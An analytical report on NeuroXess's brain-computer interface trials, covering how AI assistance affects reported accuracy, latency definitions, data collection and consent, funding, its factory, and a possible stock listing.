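In a cursor test like the one behind the spinal-injury participant's 5.2 bits per second, a wrong selection lowers the score and the next target appears. On a journey, one mistake can leave someone stuck at a gate. If a journey has $n$ independent steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing it is

$$P = p^n$$

For ten steps to all succeed 84% of the time, each must succeed about 98.3% of the time, since $0.84^{1/10} \approx 0.983$. 界面新闻 also reports that the glove picked up small objects in over 95% of tries. At exactly 95%, the user would complete ten pickups in a row only about 60% of the time.

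On a journey, the user also goes for long periods without wanting the device to do anything. In a cursor test he is nearly always trying to move the cursor, so the test is a poor measure of whether the decoder sends no commands while he talks to someone or looks in a shop window. On a journey he also has to switch between devices and keep going when he is tired, with no pause to recalibrate.

The formula is too strict if he could correct errors. With one retry at each step, he would need to get only about 87% of commands right to complete all ten steps 84% of the time. Errors may also cluster on bad days, which would make the steps less independent.

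Some help of this kind seems likely. Nexithon Technologies quotes accuracies from an earlier company release for two people with the permanent implant. The 28-year-old in Shanghai reached 96.1% after more than six months, and a 26-year-old in Nanchang reached 91.2% after four. It doesn't specify the task. If those were accuracies per command, ten commands in a row would all be right about 67% of the time for the first person and 40% for the second. An 84% success rate on a long journey would then require corrections or a good deal of help from the AI.

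### How much the AI may have done

The November reports do not explain what the AI did for Mr Song. A test NeuroXess announced on 30 September gives a better idea of how the company divides the work. Shanghai Securities News's *脑机接口临床新进展* (2026) describes a participant with the pseudonym Xiaojia, who used the implant with AI glasses to control his bed, lights and other household devices.

The glasses mapped the room, identified the area he was attending to and listed the devices there that he could control. He chose from the list and confirmed his choice through the implant, and XessOS, NeuroXess's software, sent the command. If the glasses followed the direction of his head or eyes, they did much of the selection before the decoder was needed. With two devices on the list, the brain signal would need to supply only one bit of information.

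This is a good design for home control. It could save the user from steering a cursor through several menus to reach a lamp, and it makes decoding easier. But it also makes the published accuracy hard to interpret. 界面新闻 reports almost 100% accuracy in recognising what Mr Song intended when he switched between devices, which is much easier to achieve with three options than with 30.

The wheelchair raises the same problem. If it had its own sensors, it could avoid obstacles while the user only chose a destination. He would still benefit, and a wheelchair without this help would probably be more dangerous. But the 84% would then measure the combined performance of the person, the implant and the AI, and a wheelchair that navigates well could make a mediocre decoder look excellent. To isolate the implant's contribution, NeuroXess would need to repeat the journey with the same AI and a simpler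 control, such as a voice command or a chin-operated joystick.

Xiaojia, a former animation student, also used the implant to sketch a game character and enter prompts for an AI model. The model produced several designs, he picked one, and a 3D printer made the figurine. He used the same process to design a more comfortable finger sleeve for his tablet. The sleeve helps him use the touchscreen, so he presumably has some arm movement left. His choices determined the result, but choosing among good designs takes far fewer accurate movements than drawing the whole figure.

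### Under 50 milliseconds

NeuroXess reported a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. 界面新闻 defines this as the time from receiving the neural signal to sending a control command, so it excludes the time the man needed to decide what to do and the time the wheelchair needed to respond. It may also exclude the time spent collecting enough brain activity to decode.

Jiemian News had called a delay of under 50 milliseconds "end-to-end" in its report on the June chess match between two paralysed patients. If the company measured the June and November delays the same way, the November definition is more informative, and "end-to-end" was too broad.

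A wheelchair moving at one metre a second travels five centimetres in 50 milliseconds, a small distance even in a doorway. If half a second passed between the user's attempt to stop and the wheels stopping, the chair would travel 50 centimetres, so the total response time matters much more for safety than those 50 milliseconds.

### Is Mr Song the spinal-injury participant?

Nobody has publicly connected the two. 界面新闻 describes Mr Song's condition with a term for paralysis from a high spinal injury, which would fit everyone publicly known to have the permanent implant.

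Nexithon Technologies describes Mr Song as paralysed from the chest down. It places the 28-year-old's injury at C3, high in the neck. An injury there would normally affect the shoulders and arms as well, so the two may be different people, although "from the chest down" may just be loose wording.

"Mr Song" could also be Xiaojia, who Shanghai Securities News reports injured his spinal cord at C4, slightly lower in the neck, in 2021 and received his implant in April 2026. Xiaojia is probably the 26-year-old in Nanchang, who has the same level of injury and whose four months of follow-up roughly fit an April operation. Alternatively, "Mr Song" could be someone who joined the registration trial after July.

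The identity matters because the spinal-injury participant had had his implant for just over a year by November. If he is Mr Song, SimLife is evidence that the electrodes still provide useful signals after a year. Otherwise, the tests add a result from another person but don't show how well the first implant has lasted.

### Recording 18,000 hours a year

SimLife is also meant to produce training data. According to Nexithon Technologies, NeuroXess says the site can train 20 people at once and collect about 18,000 hours of data a year, or about two and a half hours per person every day. The plan assumes a full site. Few people are publicly known to have the permanent implant so far, though the registration trial could add more.

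The article's summary calls this "neural data", but its main text says "interaction data". The difference could be large, since interaction data might include video, wheelchair movements and records of what was on the screen.

The company wants a model that interprets the user's intention, the surroundings and the stage of the task together. The basic idea is similar to adding a language model to a speech decoder. If the brain signal depends only on the intended action, then

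$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{signal, situation}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid \text{action}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})$$

Suppose the signal fits "turn off the lamp" twice as well as "open the door", but the user is in his wheelchair facing a closed door, which makes him ten times as likely to want the door opened as the lamp turned off. With these invented numbers, the system would favour the door by five to one. That would usually be right, but when he did want the lamp off, the system would choose the wrong command with high confidence.

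A general decoder would also have to work in people it was not trained on. One way to build such a decoder is to train a network to fill in hidden parts of many recordings, which doesn't require labelling what each person was trying to do. Engineers then add a small part that adapts the network to a new patient's electrodes, and train that part on a few labelled attempts.

Neuralink already has more data than NeuroXess. Nexithon Technologies reports that Neuralink had over 50,000 hours of human recordings by October, including 9,000 from one participant, and used unlabelled recordings to pretrain its decoders. Some people who had spent about ten minutes a day recalibrating now need about ten minutes a week. At full capacity, NeuroXess would need nearly three years to collect 50,000 hours.

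More hours of recordings alone may not be enough to build a decoder that works for new patients. Nine thousand hours from one person can show how a signal drifts, but they cover only one brain and one arrangement of electrodes. Precision Neuroscience's brain atlas has only about 180 hours of synchronised recordings, but they come from 70 patients, and variety between people could be more useful for such a decoder than a long recording from each. According to Nexithon Technologies, no current model generalises across people, so Tao's hope of avoiding long calibration for each patient has not been realised.

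### Consent to train a product

Motor-cortex recordings can reveal a lot about a person when combined with a record of the screen, even though they are not transcripts of thoughts. A cursor decoder's output during a payment could contain a password. Recordings made during shopping, home life and conversation would also reveal habits and relationships, and any video would include people who never joined the trial.

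Removing names gives little protection when so few people have the device. Someone who knows a participant's age, city, injury and operation date could probably identify him from published accounts alone.

The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), recommendations that implant users developed with academic researchers, treats brain-data privacy, informed consent, compensation and care after a trial as separate areas. That separation is useful here because a person may agree to recordings that help doctors judge an implant without agreeing to let the company use them to train a commercial model.

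Participants may find it difficult to refuse commercial use of their data if the sessions that train them to use the implant also collect that data. A fair arrangement would let them refuse and still get the same training and technical support, and would explain what happens if they withdraw. NeuroXess could delete a person's recordings fairly easily, but removing the recordings' influence from a trained network is much harder, and retraining the network without them could be expensive. The company does not appear to have published its consent terms for SimLife.

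Publicity also affects consent. Economic Observer's *那些用上脑机接口的人们* (2026) describes a man with paralysed legs who looked for a BCI trial after watching an online video from Huashan Hospital of a paralysed patient lifting bricks and dumbbells. He later joined a trial of another implant in Beijing and learned to walk with a frame. But Wang Yihe, a neurosurgeon at the hospital that ran the trial, said that BCIs don't work for everyone and that many patients believe one will return them to normal, which is "basically impossible". A film of a man going shopping by thought could easily encourage the same belief, especially if it leaves out the failed journeys.

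### Seven hundred million yuan

NeuroXess announced its Series B, a later-stage round of private investment, on 28 October. TechNode's *Brain-computer interface startup NeuroXess raises RMB 700 million in Series B funding* (2026) names SDIC Juli, Shenzhen Capital Group and Qinzhi Capital as joint lead investors. The money is for clinical trials in several hospitals, applications to regulators, manufacturing and new products.

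DoNews' *脑虎科技完成7亿元B轮融资，推进‘三全’脑机接口临床与量产* (2026), a brief written by an AI model, also names IDG Capital and China Fortune-Tech Capital (中芯聚源) as investors. It reports that earlier backers Shanda and Zhongping Capital invested more. It lists language and vision interfaces among the planned products and says the company aims for large-scale medical use within two years.

That target leaves little room for delay. The registration trial started in July, at 15 hospitals according to Nexithon Technologies and nearly 20 according to TechNode. Each participant needs six months of follow-up, and the regulator then has to review the results. Approval within two years is plausible, but large-scale use also depends on trained surgeons, insurance and patients who want the operation.

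By October the company counted 65 clinical cases, compared with 54 human implantations the previous December. If the two figures are comparable, it added 11 in about ten months.

### A factory before an approval

The planned factory covers 14,300 square metres in Ganjiang New District, Jiangxi province. Construction started in January 2026. TechNode gives a planned capacity of 10,000 systems a year, while Nexithon Technologies gives "tens of thousands". The difference may come from translation, because a Chinese phrase meaning "on the scale of ten thousand" can be translated either way.

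At 10,000 systems a year, the factory would take less than three days to make 65, the number of cases the company has had to date. Finding enough eligible patients may be hard. Economic Observer reports that Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing had 300 to 400 people with spinal cord injuries in its database and enrolled only about ten after several rounds of screening. At that rate, NeuroXess would have to screen 300,000 to 400,000 people a year to find 10,000 patients. Ordinary treatment has less strict criteria than trials, so the real number would be lower, but NeuroXess would probably also need approval for conditions other than spinal injury to use the factory's full capacity.

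NeuroXess still has good reason to start early. Regulators review how a company manufactures an implant as well as how patients fare, so the company needs a working production process before approval. Trial results are also more convincing when the tested devices come from the same process as the ones for sale. If NeuroXess waited for approval before it started building, patients could wait another year or more for a device regulators had already approved.

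The risk is that the trial shows the device needs to change. If cables broke in the neck or the battery wore out too quickly, the company might have to redesign the parts and replace some of the equipment that makes them. If regulators rejected its application, it would have an expensive building and no product. Even an approved implant would have to compete with NEO, which is already on sale and needs simpler surgery.

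A small production line that can make devices for the trial and the first year of sales seems clearly worth building now, but equipment for 10,000 systems a year is much harder to justify. How quickly NeuroXess fills the building with specialised machines matters more than the building's size. The company has not said how much capacity it will install before the trial results arrive.

### The reported prospectus

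Nexithon Technologies wrote on 20 November that Chinese outlets had reported a NeuroXess prospectus four days earlier. Its article doesn't name the outlets or the stock exchange, and it gives no revenue, losses or risks. It calls for some caution because it dates the Mandarin result to July 2025 and gives the speed as about 50 words a minute, whereas the published study appeared in November and measured characters. No prospectus from the company appears to be public, so the reported filing still needs confirmation.

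A filing in 2026 would be earlier than planned. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese BCI Firm BrainXBot Hails Breakthrough in Mind Control*, the chief executive, Peng Lei, said in June 2024 that the company intended to list around 2028, on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market or in Hong Kong. In early 2025, Tao expected to complete the device's registration within three years. Under those timetables, stock-market investors would probably have known before buying shares whether the implant had been approved.

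Competition may have changed the timing. Several Chinese BCI companies are trying to become the first to list:

| Company | Reported step in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BrainCo | Confidential filing in Hong Kong early in the year | Cailian Press |
| Neuracle | STAR Market application in June | PEdaily |
| Shuli | Started pre-listing preparation for the STAR Market by September | PEdaily |
| StairMed | Started pre-listing preparation in November | 金融界 |

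Cailian Press's *博睿康火速披露招股书 强脑科技今年初递表港交所* (2026) and PEdaily's *一位生物女博士要敲钟了* (2026) cover the first three, and 金融界's *腾讯阿里投的脑机接口公司，筹备IPO* (2026) covers StairMed. BrainCo's confidential filing shows that a company can apply in Hong Kong without publishing its prospectus straight away. NeuroXess could have done the same, which would explain the lack of a public document.

Neuracle's prospectus gives some idea of the finances of a company in this field. Neuracle had revenue of 108 million yuan in 2025 and lost 230 million. It wants to raise 2.5 billion yuan, with 1.54 billion for BCI research, 410 million for production and 550 million for working capital. If NeuroXess's factory cost as much as Neuracle plans to spend on production, it would use more than half of NeuroXess's Series B.

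If NeuroXess's prospectus becomes public, it could include details missing from the company's demonstrations. Investors will want to know how many people have the permanent implant, how many had serious complications and how much each system costs to make. Patients also have reason to read it, because they may need replacement batteries, software and repairs for decades. Economic Observer reports that it is still unsettled who is responsible for maintaining an implant after its maker goes bankrupt. A listing could make bankruptcy less likely by bringing in money, but spending too much on a factory before approval could make it more likely.
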